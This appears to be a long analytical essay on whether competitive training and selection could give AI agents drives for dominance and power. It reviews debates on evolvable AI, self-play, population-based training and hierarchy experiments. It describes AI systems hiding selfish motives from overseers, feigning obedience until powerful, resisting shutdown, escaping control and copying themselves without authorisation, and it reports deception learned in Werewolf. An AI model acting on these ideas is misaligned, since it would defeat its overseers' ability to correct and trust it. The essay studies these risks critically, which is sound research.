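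They admit that AI differs from aviation in two ways. People can use it for far more things, so regulators can't easily list everything that might go wrong. Its inner workings are also hard to understand. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still got the animals they wanted, although breeding sometimes produced mistakes, such as poisonous potatoes.

A domesticated system isn't necessarily a safe one. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

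A clever system might also notice what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument close to circular, because only a system that is already selfish would have something to hide. Their reply to Hendrycks is fair if selection among products has to explain where the selfishness came from, but it doesn't work if the system acquired a selfish motive earlier, during training.

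Boudry and Friederich also accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They discuss Robotic Park, a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles and millions of robots inside fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of this contest could produce robots that strive for dominance and resist anyone who tries to switch them off.

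In Robotic Park, people build the wall and the factory, but fights determine which robots get copied. Similarly, when developers train agents against one another, they choose the game, but success in it determines which behaviour training strengthens. The developers may then release only the agents that pass a test of obedience, as a breeder would, but every agent they can choose from has already been trained through competition.

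### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They discuss AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it.

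The simulation Tierra is a contained example of the ecosystem kind. In it, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without an assigned goal. Parasites and deception have evolved there. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which researchers are likewise letting AI agents evolve in virtual worlds without a stated objective.

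Müller and colleagues doubt that the breeder scenario is as safe as animal breeding. A farmer who selects cows for their milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems deceive people and escape human control.

Attempts at control can also backfire. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that imperfect control of AI systems' reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help them escape that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Such a system needn't be very intelligent or want to dominate anyone, since even the rabies virus, which has no motives, manipulates the mammals it infects.

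In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry replied that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have been improving chess computers for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

Some of the strongest chess programs learned by playing against themselves, and they show that competition doesn't give every agent a general drive for power. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. It can't gather money, recruit allies or find its off switch, so it had no chance to learn that any of these could help it win. Training agents in a world where they do help would be a much better test of whether competition produces such a drive.

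Müller and colleagues also pointed out that many people now copy and modify AI models, including hobbyists and criminals, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answered that dogs and crops never had a single breeder either, and that thousands of people with different tastes are more likely to produce many kinds of system than one selfish kind. He accepted that a criminal may well breed a harmful system, but argued that it would be harmful in the way the criminal wanted.

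Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close an ecosystem scenario is. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry notes that people chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving programming problems. An agent therefore leaves descendants by writing good code and does not need to outfight other agents.

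PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026, along with a response. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders can test only what a system does, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A system that can copy itself has one of the abilities it would need in an ecosystem scenario, although evolution did not cause this copying.

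Boudry thinks AI systems will probably escape human control and reproduce at some point, and he supports a ban on releasing systems that can do so. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the others. A practical difficulty, according to Rana and Singh (2026) in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, is that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when a system had become evolvable enough to require controls.

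### Competition before release

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller mostly discuss selection among systems that people already use. Competition inside a training run is a different process, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

| | Selection among systems in use | Competition in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which systems spread or disappear | The policies of the agents in training |
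| What brings success | Pleasing customers or, without human control, making more copies | Doing well in a game with other agents |
| Who can discourage domination | Customers, companies and regulators | Opponents that fight back, and developers who penalise it |

An AI agent in a competitive training game may earn points by bullying its opponents, who can't return it the way a customer can return an assistant that bullies her. A system could therefore learn to push others around in training and later face strong market pressure to be polite.

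Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and doesn't make whole systems struggle to survive. Boudry concludes that a language model has nothing at stake when it appears to deceive someone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. He also distinguishes the goals of evolved animals, which have an impulse to preserve themselves and drives that they carry from one situation to another, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems.

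This is a good reason not to assume that a language model has a survival instinct. But an individual can have a motive without any such stake. A man who protects his adopted daughter gains no descendants by it, but his wish to protect her is real. Boudry could reply that evolution gave humans the capacity for that motive long ago. An AI agent's corresponding history is its training, so the question is what motives training can produce.

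Boudry says that a desire for dominance must come either from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out learning, since the robot at the charging dock could have learned to want to get ahead of others.

### Ngo's argument about core motivations

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses this possibility in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He starts from an idea in Leibo, Hughes and colleagues' *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), that agents which compete and cooperate can keep creating new problems for one another. If two agents learn to guard a food store together, for example, the others have to break up the partnership or form a larger one.

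Ngo imagines developers who train agents in a large virtual world and reward them for gathering food. The developers have no use for the food, but want the agents to learn general skills, such as communication and reasoning about the physical world, that the agents can later use for real work. Much of what the agents learn will therefore depend on what the other agents do, and only loosely on the choice of food as the reward.

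Gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost any situation in such a world. Ngo expects agents to develop core motivations to do both. If they did, the premise that training produces a motive would hold.

He then considers what happens when the developers train an agent briefly for a real job, such as running a company. A chief executive who hoards resources is a bad one, so this training penalises hoarding. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could keep the desire and work out that it will get more in the long run by acting as a good chief executive until it has enough power to stop. The developers would see the same behaviour in both cases.

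Ngo thinks an AI is more likely to pretend not to have the desire than to lose it, because pretending takes one extra inference, whereas losing the desire means undoing something that a very long period of training kept reinforcing. He compares this with people, who after a long evolutionary history can learn a modern job in only a few years, and who keep their basic biological drives while they do it.

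Ngo distinguishes his argument from Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, which starts with an agent that already has goals. Ngo asks how training gives an agent its goals. Russell's robot protects itself so that it can fetch the coffee, but Ngo's agent may have come to value resources for their own sake because they were so often useful.

The argument depends on some large assumptions. An agent might learn hundreds of separate habits instead of one general desire. That seems more likely in a narrow game, like the robots' corridor, than in a varied world where a general desire would save a lot of separate learning.

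Counting inferences is also a weak way to predict what training will do. Training makes whatever changes improve the score. If pretending takes effort, or if the agent sometimes slips and hoards, further training could weaken the desire as well as the behaviour.

A desire for resources and allies is also not quite a desire for rank. An agent that values allies might treat them well, as members of a large alliance might treat each other. Ngo's argument supports a prediction of dominance only if controlling others was also reliably useful during training. It might not have been if weaker agents could leave or combine against a bully.

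The order of training also matters. In Ngo's scenario, a long period of competition comes before the real job. Developers of language models normally start with human-written text, so any competition comes later and acts on a system that has already learned much about human cooperation and ambition. By Ngo's reasoning, the earlier and longer stage should be harder to override.

Ngo suggested putting human instructions into the virtual world from early on, with large rewards for following them. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obedience doesn't just coincide with gathering resources. One commenter objected that agents might still learn to obey in order to get resources, which would recreate the problem of the obedient chief executive. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that timing would help, because teaching obedience a fifth of the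 way through training might shape what an agent wants, while teaching it at the very end might only change how the agent gets it.

To tell the difference, developers would have to make the agent believe that obedience would never bring it more resources, and then see whether it still obeyed.

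## Competitive training compared with selection in social groups

Ngo's virtual world and Robotic Park are both based on the idea that competition between AI agents would resemble the competition that shaped animals. The two kinds of competition are alike in that the benefit of aggression depends on how opponents behave. But the models in which selection produced a motive had other features: selection changed what animals found rewarding, the same rivals met repeatedly, and winning a fight brought food or offspring later. Developers can leave any of these out of a training run.

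### One round of self-play

OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated humanoid robots that learned to wrestle by trying to push each other out of a ring. In this kind of self-play, the robot plays a batch of matches, and the training program scores each one, for example 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the robot wins half its matches overall, for an average score of 0, but wins 60% of the matches it starts in a crouch, for an average of 0.2. The program then adjusts the weights of the robot's neural network to make crouching more likely. It saves a copy of the updated network, chooses the next opponent and starts another batch.

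A robot that can't stand up rarely wins, so the researchers also rewarded standing and moving at first. They gradually cut these rewards to zero, after which only winning and losing counted.

Robots that trained against a single opponent learned to counter that opponent's behavior and failed against others. OpenAI therefore drew opponents from several policies trained in parallel and from earlier stages of training, instead of always using the latest copy.

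Rock–paper–scissors shows another reason to keep old opponents. A policy that mostly plays rock and trains against a copy of itself shifts to paper. Later versions shift to scissors and then back to rock, so each beats the last but none is better overall. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) simulates a smooth version of this cycle, starting with 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors. After 50,000 small steps, the policy played rock 41.9% of the time and was still cycling. Its average score was zero throughout, so it would have looked settled on a chart of its scores. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, a policy gains nothing by switching.

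A stag competes only with living stags, whereas a training pool can include policies from much earlier in training, and developers decide how often each appears. Including early policies can weaken the check on aggression. In a hawk–dove game where the prize is worth 2 points and an injury loses 4, hawks stop doing better than doves once they make up half the population. If developers always filled at least half the pool with early policies that play dove, playing hawk would never do worse than playing dove, even if all the later policies played hawk.

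### When learning follows the replicator equation

In 1997 the economists Börgers and Sarin proved a formal link between learning and evolution. Their learner plays hawk with probability p. After each contest it gets a payoff u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and becomes more likely to repeat what it just did:

new probability = old probability + a × u × (1 − old probability)

Here a is a small step size. The probability of the other action falls by the same amount.

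The learner plays hawk a share p of the time, which raises p by a × f_H × (1 − p) on average, where f_H is the average payoff to hawk. The rest of the time it plays dove, which lowers p by a × f_D × p, where f_D is the average payoff to dove. Taken together, the average change is:

change in p = a × p(1 − p)(f_H − f_D)

The learner's overall average payoff, f̄, is p × f_H + (1 − p) × f_D, so the right-hand side equals a × p(f_H − f̄). Apart from the step size, this is the replicator equation for the share of hawks. As the steps become very small, the learner's behaviour follows that equation over any fixed period.

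In the biological version, p was a share of a population, but here it is the probability that one agent acts in a certain way. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this correspondence population–policy equivalence. Training can make an action more common in an agent's behavior, much as selection can make a type of animal more common in a species.

The outcome depends on whether the players share a policy. If one policy plays both sides, p settles at one half in the example. If two agents learn separately and play hawk with probabilities p and q, there are two equations:

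dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

Once q rises slightly above one half, p falls, which makes q rise further. One agent ends up always playing hawk and the other always playing dove, as the two corridor robots did. A pair of separate learners will usually settle into a dominance relation like this. Garrido-Merchán's conclusion from the hawk–dove game, that a training population competing over resources will settle at the stable mixture, applies instead to a shared policy or a large crowd of strangers.

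The theorem supports the idea that training and selection can find similar contest strategies, but not that they produce similar motives. This is because the game fixes the payoffs f_H and f_D, and the equation has no term for a reward bias of the kind that evolved in simulated animals.

### What changes in a large network

Most modern training uses policy gradients, which adjust a network's weights to raise the average reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the ordinary form of this method multiplies the adjustment for each action by that action's probability. With two actions, one of which has probability p, learning then runs at 2p(1 − p) times the speed of the replicator equation. This is half the speed when p is 50% and about a fiftieth when p is 1%.

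Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of matching coins, in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails from then on. The ordinary learner is slow to switch. When they added a useless third option, which forfeits the round, the ordinary learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed nearly constant for a learner using a rule closely related to the replicator equation.

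An agent that has learned to yield may keep yielding long after its rival has become weak, because it almost never tries anything else. In a test for persistence, this could look like deep-seated submission.

A mathematical correction called the natural gradient restores the replicator equation, according to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). Other gaps remain. Most of the proofs cover one-shot games in which actions don't change the surroundings, as *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) points out. Wrestlers, however, change their situation as they move around the ring. The proofs also average out chance, which Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi regard as a weakness when the aim is to understand individual decisions. PPO, the algorithm that trained the wrestling robots, takes the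 replicator form only if the program estimates each action's value correctly, according to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021).

The most important difference for motives is that a network uses the same weights in many situations, so adjusting it to play better in one can change what it does in others, including in ways that nobody rewarded. Börgers and Sarin's learner can change one probability without changing anything else.

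Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The trait score s measures how much of a trait an output shows, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The first term is the covariance of s and ω, which is large when the outputs that become more common also show more of the trait. The second term averages Δs, any change in the same output's trait score, and gives more weight to outputs that have become more common.

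Suppose half of a negotiating agent's messages contain threats, and an update makes those messages 1.1 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely. The share of messages containing threats rises from 50% to 55%. This could happen even if the threats had no effect, as long as they tended to appear alongside better offers.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The covariance term closely predicted the change.

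The equation's other term matters more for drives. An agent might make the same generous offer before and after an update, first to reach a fair deal and later to win trust it can exploit. Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside a model, but they trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept this term at zero. Their results therefore don't show whether training can change an agent's aim without changing its behaviour.

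The replicator equation can still be useful for large models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a version of it for a common way of training language models with an imperfect grader. Wrong answers die out if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, fitted a single constant to one run and then used such an equation to predict how much reward different parts of training would gain. It found that changes in behaviour were easier to predict when researchers considered both how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brought. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, to help find the causes of misaligned traits.

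### Games with a safe strategy and games that need allies

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock–paper–scissors, choosing among the three options at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. A player using such a strategy doesn't need to recognise the opponent, remember earlier games or care who ranks higher. Threats are useless because anything that hurts the opponent helps the player, who would do it anyway.

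Adding a third player changes this. Suppose three players divide 12 points by majority vote. Any two can take 6 each and leave the third with nothing, so no strategy guarantees a player anything. The player left out can then offer one of the pair 7 points and keep 5, and whoever is left out next can make another offer. A player's earnings depend on its allies and, if the same players meet again, on whether the others expect it to keep its word.

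In mixed-motive games, threats can work because both sides can lose. A robot that visibly enters a corridor every time can score 10 points, because its partner does better by letting it through and getting 8 than by crashing and losing 5.

But the same game also penalises a simple preference for beating others. A robot that cared only about finishing ahead of its partner would rather crash and tie than go second and finish 2 points behind. If its partner never yields, the robot loses 5 points each time when it could have earned 8 by going second, so training discourages it from refusing to yield.

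A two-player zero-sum game does not penalize an interest in rank, because scoring points and beating the opponent are the same thing. The safe strategy therefore shows that a chess program can win without any interest in rank, but it does not show that training would remove such an interest if it arose.

Training doesn't always find the safe strategy either. In a version of rock–paper–scissors with unequal payoffs, Hennes and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradients did not settle on it, even when the policy was averaged over time, but the replicator equation did.

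### The two processes side by side

| | Animals in a social group | Basic self-play |
|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Genes, including those that affect what feels rewarding | All the network's weights, including everything it has learned |
| Who sets the reward | Selection, over generations | The developers |
| Can rivals recognise each other? | Often | Usually not |
| Do the same rivals meet again? | Yes, and they remember | Yes, but each match usually starts afresh |
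| Does rank bring later gains? | Yes: food, mates or safety | No, winning gives no advantage in the next match |
| Do players share weights? | No, each has its own brain | Usually, or one player is an older copy of the other |

Competitive training differs most from selection in social groups in how the reward is set. In the animal models, selection slowly changed the rewards while individuals learned quickly from them. Basic self-play includes only the learning, because nobody varies the reward and keeps the versions that produce winners. An inflated reward for winning therefore cannot evolve as it did in McNamara and colleagues' simulations.

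That argument has a gap, because a large network may itself contain something like a slow and a fast process. A network with memory can adjust its behaviour during a long match to pursue an aim represented in its weights. Training would then act on that aim over many matches, as selection acts on an animal's rewards over generations. Whether this happens can't be determined from the design of the training run, so it has to be checked in the finished network.

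Agents can also exploit one another's learning without any change in their rewards. Bouteiller et al. (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 agents that learned at the same time from meetings between random pairs. Some agents took into account how their opponents would learn, and in the hawk–dove game these agents delayed the move towards cooperation. They influenced their opponents' learning by calculation, which leaves less need for a motive such as the inflated taste for food through which McNamara and colleagues' animals influenced their companions' learning.

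Without recognition, repeated meetings and later gains, high rank brings no benefit beyond the current match, so training does not favour seeking it. Developers can add all three by giving agents names, memories and a world that carries on between contests. They can also let agents choose their partners, which changes the mix of opponents each agent learns from, as *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) notes.

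### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

Population-based training resembles evolution more than basic self-play does. Developers train many agents at once and replace weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents this way to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Teams of two tried to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and a player could send an opponent back to its base by tagging it. The team with more captures after five minutes won.

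An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game, so a single result at the end gives it little to learn from. Agents trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing. Each agent was therefore given an internal reward, a table of 13 numbers for events such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or a capture by a teammate. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximize this reward.

Meanwhile, the program estimated from past games how likely each agent was to beat another. The agent less likely to win copied the other's network, 13 numbers, and training settings, such as the learning rate. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

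This process has both parts of the animal models. Reinforcement learning changed behaviour to suit the internal rewards, and copying kept the rewards of agents that won. The reward for picking up the opposing flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when an opponent captured the flag roughly doubled.

The growing reward for tagging resembles the reward for aggression that evolved in Leimar and Bshary's animals, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. Picking up a flag is a good skill to learn first, and tagging may be worth practising only once agents can find their way around. The program also copied the network and the numbers together, so a set of numbers could spread just because it belonged to a skilled agent.

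Much of the training setup did not evolve. The researchers chose the 13 events and decided which ones counted as good or bad. Every agent began with a positive number for capturing a flag and a negative one for getting tagged, and changes of 20% can't reverse a number's sign. No event measured rank, such as having a higher rating than an opponent or making a teammate give way, so a reward for rank could not evolve. Agents were always copied for winning, so that criterion did not evolve either.

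An animal keeps learning from food throughout its life, but after training, the 13 numbers no longer changed the agents' weights. They could still affect an agent's choices, because the network took its latest internal reward as an input. Any lasting motive would have to be in the weights, which determine how the network responds to that input. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the network encoded facts such as who held the flag, but they did not test whether it valued anything.

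Each agent had its own weights, although copying left some agents with similar ones. The 30 agents met repeatedly over about 450,000 games, but the program drew new teams and a new map for each game, so the agents had little reason to recognise one another. A high rating protected an agent from replacement but gave it no privileges within the game. Highly rated agents did get stronger teammates and opponents, because the program tended to group players of similar skill.

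Rank determined which agents were copied, much as it affects which animals reproduce in many social groups. But an agent could not see its rating or use it to get anything, so this setup is better evidence that rewards can evolve under competition than that a desire for rank would evolve.

### Self-play with language models

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways researchers have extended self-play to language models. In some methods, a model invents, solves and checks its own problems. In others, such as SPIRAL, models play simple games against themselves. Most of this work uses competition to teach general skills.

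In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one small model act as both Challenger and Solver. As Challenger, the model follows a special instruction to write a task, and as Solver it answers the task several times. A separate reward model scores each answer. The Solver's reward is that score, and the Challenger's is the negative of the Solver's average score, so the game is zero-sum.

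Suppose the Challenger writes two tasks, and the Solver averages 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other. The average across both is 0.6, so the update makes tasks like the harder one more likely and tasks like the easier one less likely. It also makes the Solver's better-than-average answers to each task more likely, and both changes are made to the same set of weights.

The Challenger's tasks grew harder, from a question about Montessori classrooms to a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. But some runs degenerated, and with one reward model the Solver answered most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues then gave both roles an extra reward for the quality of the exchange, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

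The resulting model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, close to the 40.9% won by a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions. The purely competitive version won 40.1%. A model compared with itself would win about a third, because the comparisons allow ties.

Kuba and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, whereas selection has no comparable penalty for differing from an ancestor. The penalty stopped the Challenger from writing meaningless text to defeat the Solver.

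#### One model in every part

Jiang and colleagues use self-play for whole conversations. A single model plays every participant, each with its own description and goal. On each turn, all the participants speak at once, and the program adds their remarks to a shared history. Each participant gets a reward when the conversation ends.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights trained by playing both sides of conversations between people with conflicting goals, such as a buyer and a seller. GPT-5 scored each side on seven criteria, including progress towards the goal, the relationship between the two people and respect for social rules. In later conversations with the original model, the trained model was better at persuasion and at seeking compromise.

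Jiang and colleagues present this as collaboration learned under competing goals. But the judge awarded points for a good relationship, so the result doesn't show that competition alone produces compromise.

The other experiment used Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to avoid discovery while the group votes players out. Everyone on the winning team got 1 and everyone on the losing team got 0, with a 25% cut for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played as the werewolves.

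Werewolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those eliminated. They had also manipulated votes more often, in 43% of cases compared with 26%. These figures compare players within games rather than the model before and after training, so they show that deception was associated with survival but not how much training increased it.

One team always wins at Werewolf, however badly everyone plays, so careless remarks by the winners also earned a reward. Training failed until Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to withhold credit from poor remarks. They had first trained the model on games played by human experts, so some of its tactics may have come from people.

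In all these uses, the developers set the reward, every update passes on the whole network, and the same weights play every part. They differ in the social features:

| | Language Self-Play | Two-person conversations | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can players recognise each other? | No | Yes, by their descriptions | Yes, by player number |
| Do they meet repeatedly? | No, one task and one answer | Only within a conversation | Over several rounds of one game |
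| Does standing bring later gains? | No | The judge rewards a good relationship, but nothing follows from it | Yes, trusted players are more likely to survive the next vote |

Werewolf comes closest to life in a social group, since players need allies and benefit from being trusted, but a player's standing disappears when the game ends. The model may be a werewolf in one game and a villager in the next, and it plays both accuser and accused in every accusation, so training rewards the same weights for deceiving the group and for exposing the deceiver. That could teach a model to identify its role and act accordingly. Training would reward a lasting preference for high rank only if the same player carried its standing into later games.

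## Hierarchies and alliances among small reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike in Werewolf, an agent's status can last beyond a single game if the same agents keep meeting and can tell one another apart. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents under these conditions, and the agents formed stable rankings.

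### Six agents and a game of Chicken

Chicken is another name for the hawk–dove game, after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. In the version that Rachum and colleagues call Chicken Coop, each agent has its own neural network. The program divides the six agents into random pairs, and each pair plays a single round. An agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent, and then plays hawk or dove for these points:

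| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

After every 512 rounds, PPO updates each network to raise that agent's own score. No part of the reward refers to rank.

Rachum and colleagues count one agent as dominant over another if, when the two meet, its rate of playing hawk is more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's. They trained 300 groups and report in a shorter version of the paper that every group settled into a hierarchy, with 248 different hierarchies in all.

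Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns of who dominates whom. Only 720 of these rank the agents in a single order from top to bottom. The rest contain cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 98% of groups would contain a cycle, but only 17 of the 248 hierarchies (7%) did.

A likely reason is that an agent uses the same weights against all its opponents. Learning to play hawk against one probably makes it slightly more likely to play hawk against the rest, much as a hen that has lost to one bird may give way to the next.

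Luck seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. Even the most common hierarchy appeared in only three groups. The groups produced 231 different hierarchies, and random selection from the 720 possible ones would have produced a little over 230.

### Why the subordinate yields

If an agent's opponent plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p on average, and playing dove earns −2p. The two are equal when p is 5/13, or about 38%. If both agents play hawk at that rate, each averages −2 × 5/13, or about −0.77.

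Two separate learners drift away from this balance, as the corridor robots did, until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. The dominant agent then gains 5 a round and the subordinate loses 2.

The subordinate was better off at the balance, but it can't return there by changing only its own play. If it plays hawk against an opponent that always plays hawk, it gets −10 instead of −2. Playing hawk would be the better choice only if the dominant agent played dove more than 62% of the time.

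Most agents gain from the arrangement. In a line of six, an agent that dominates k of its five companions averages this much per round:

(5k − 2(5 − k))/5

From top to bottom, the six agents average 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. Only the bottom agent does worse than the −0.77 that everyone would get at the balance. The two lowest agents would do better if all six always played dove, since each would then get 0, but a group of doves is unstable here, as it is among animals.

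### Recognition and newcomers

To test whether these rankings depend on recognition, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten groups at each of 11 noise levels. The less reliably agents could identify their opponents, the smaller the differences in aggression within pairs.

Agents that can't tell their companions apart can't play hawk against one and dove against another, so six such agents can't form a full ranking. With these payoffs, they could still divide into two permanent hawks and four permanent doves, and none would gain by switching, but the two hawks would clash every time they met.

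Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of its members. They moved up to four agents from a trained group into a new group and filled the other places with untrained agents, which took the missing members' numbers. When two experienced agents joined four newcomers, the newcomers reproduced a median of 80% of the relationships among the agents they replaced, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

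Two agents can pass on relationships in which they had no part. Suppose the experienced agents held the second and fifth ranks, and one newcomer has the old leader's number while another has the bottom agent's. Both experienced agents yield to the first newcomer, which learns to play hawk, and attack the second, which learns to play dove. When the two newcomers meet, these habits can determine which one yields.

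The experienced agents treat the newcomers in third and fourth place alike, so they give no guidance about which should dominate. If the experienced agents settled the order of every pair of newcomers they ranked between, and chance settled the rest, the newcomers would reproduce 75% of the order on average, which is close to what happened.

Rachum and colleagues call the dominant agents "enforcers", because a subordinate that plays hawk against them gets −10. But the dominant agent also gets −10 in that round, and playing dove would have limited its loss to 2. Both agents move at the same time, so the dominant agent can't be reacting to the challenge. It is only making the move that usually earns it 5. A person who did the same might be accepting the loss to defend her position.

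The comparison with animals is less informative. Rachum and colleagues compared their results with data on 14 groups of four hens, and found that hens and agents both tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. They also compared 30 groups of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both the agent and mouse groups, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to belong to a cycle.

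But one would expect that pattern in almost any nearly linear hierarchy, because an animal in the middle has close rivals both above and below it, while one at either end has them on only one side. Rachum and colleagues also chose the agents' learning rate to match the mice as closely as possible. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that mice and agents reach their rankings in the same way.

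### A ranking without a drive for rank

Each episode of Chicken Coop is a single round, and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so an agent can't plan to accept a loss now in exchange for a higher rank later. It also can't observe its own rank. A stable hierarchy can therefore appear without any agent having a drive for status or even seeking power as a means to something else. Instead, each agent has learned a role for each of its five companions. In Leimar's biological models, by contrast, selection also changed how rewarding the animals found aggression.

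Hierarchies don't need competition either. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) studied agents that shared a goal and learned to push a box together. It traced the hierarchy among them by calculating how strongly each agent's actions depended on the states of the others.

Rachum and colleagues did not set out to test for a drive, and their experiments leave most of the three tests undone.

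Nobody ran the persistence test, which would change the points so that dominance was no longer rewarded, for example by giving a hawk −1 against a dove, and then let the agents continue to learn. Agents that had only learned roles should gradually stop playing hawk. In preliminary runs with a higher learning rate, agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another, so these roles can change.

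The experimenters also did not run the sacrifice test. They could add a third action that earned 6 points but counted as giving way. An agent that only maximized points would take it. Rachum and colleagues suggest a related change for future work, attaching a penalty to high rank.

In the experiment with newcomers, the new agents used the old members' numbers, so the experienced agents could not tell that their partners were new. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether their behavior carries over to new partners. There was also no new task, and these networks could hardly attempt one, since they can only turn an opponent's number into a choice between hawk and dove.

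### Scarcity, patience and aggression

In a longer game, an agent can attack now and benefit later. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) studied this in two games that shaped much of the later research.

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and get a point for each apple they collect. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a fixed time. Tagging a rival with the beam earns no points, and its only benefit is the chance to collect apples alone.

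Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when tagged players stayed out longer.

Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also fired at rivals more often. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away is worth about 61% of an apple now. At 0.9 it is worth about 0.5%, so removing a rival would hardly seem worthwhile. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents with the higher discount factor did not learn to attack.

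This is a very simple case of seeking power as a means to an end. Agents became aggressive only when aggression led to apples. However, agents that never learned to attack can't show whether an established habit of attacking would fade once it stopped leading to apples.

Leibo and colleagues came close to testing whether aggressive agents keep firing when apples are plentiful. They matched aggressive agents from harsh settings with peaceful agents from plentiful ones under various conditions, but used the matches to calculate the payoffs of each style of play.

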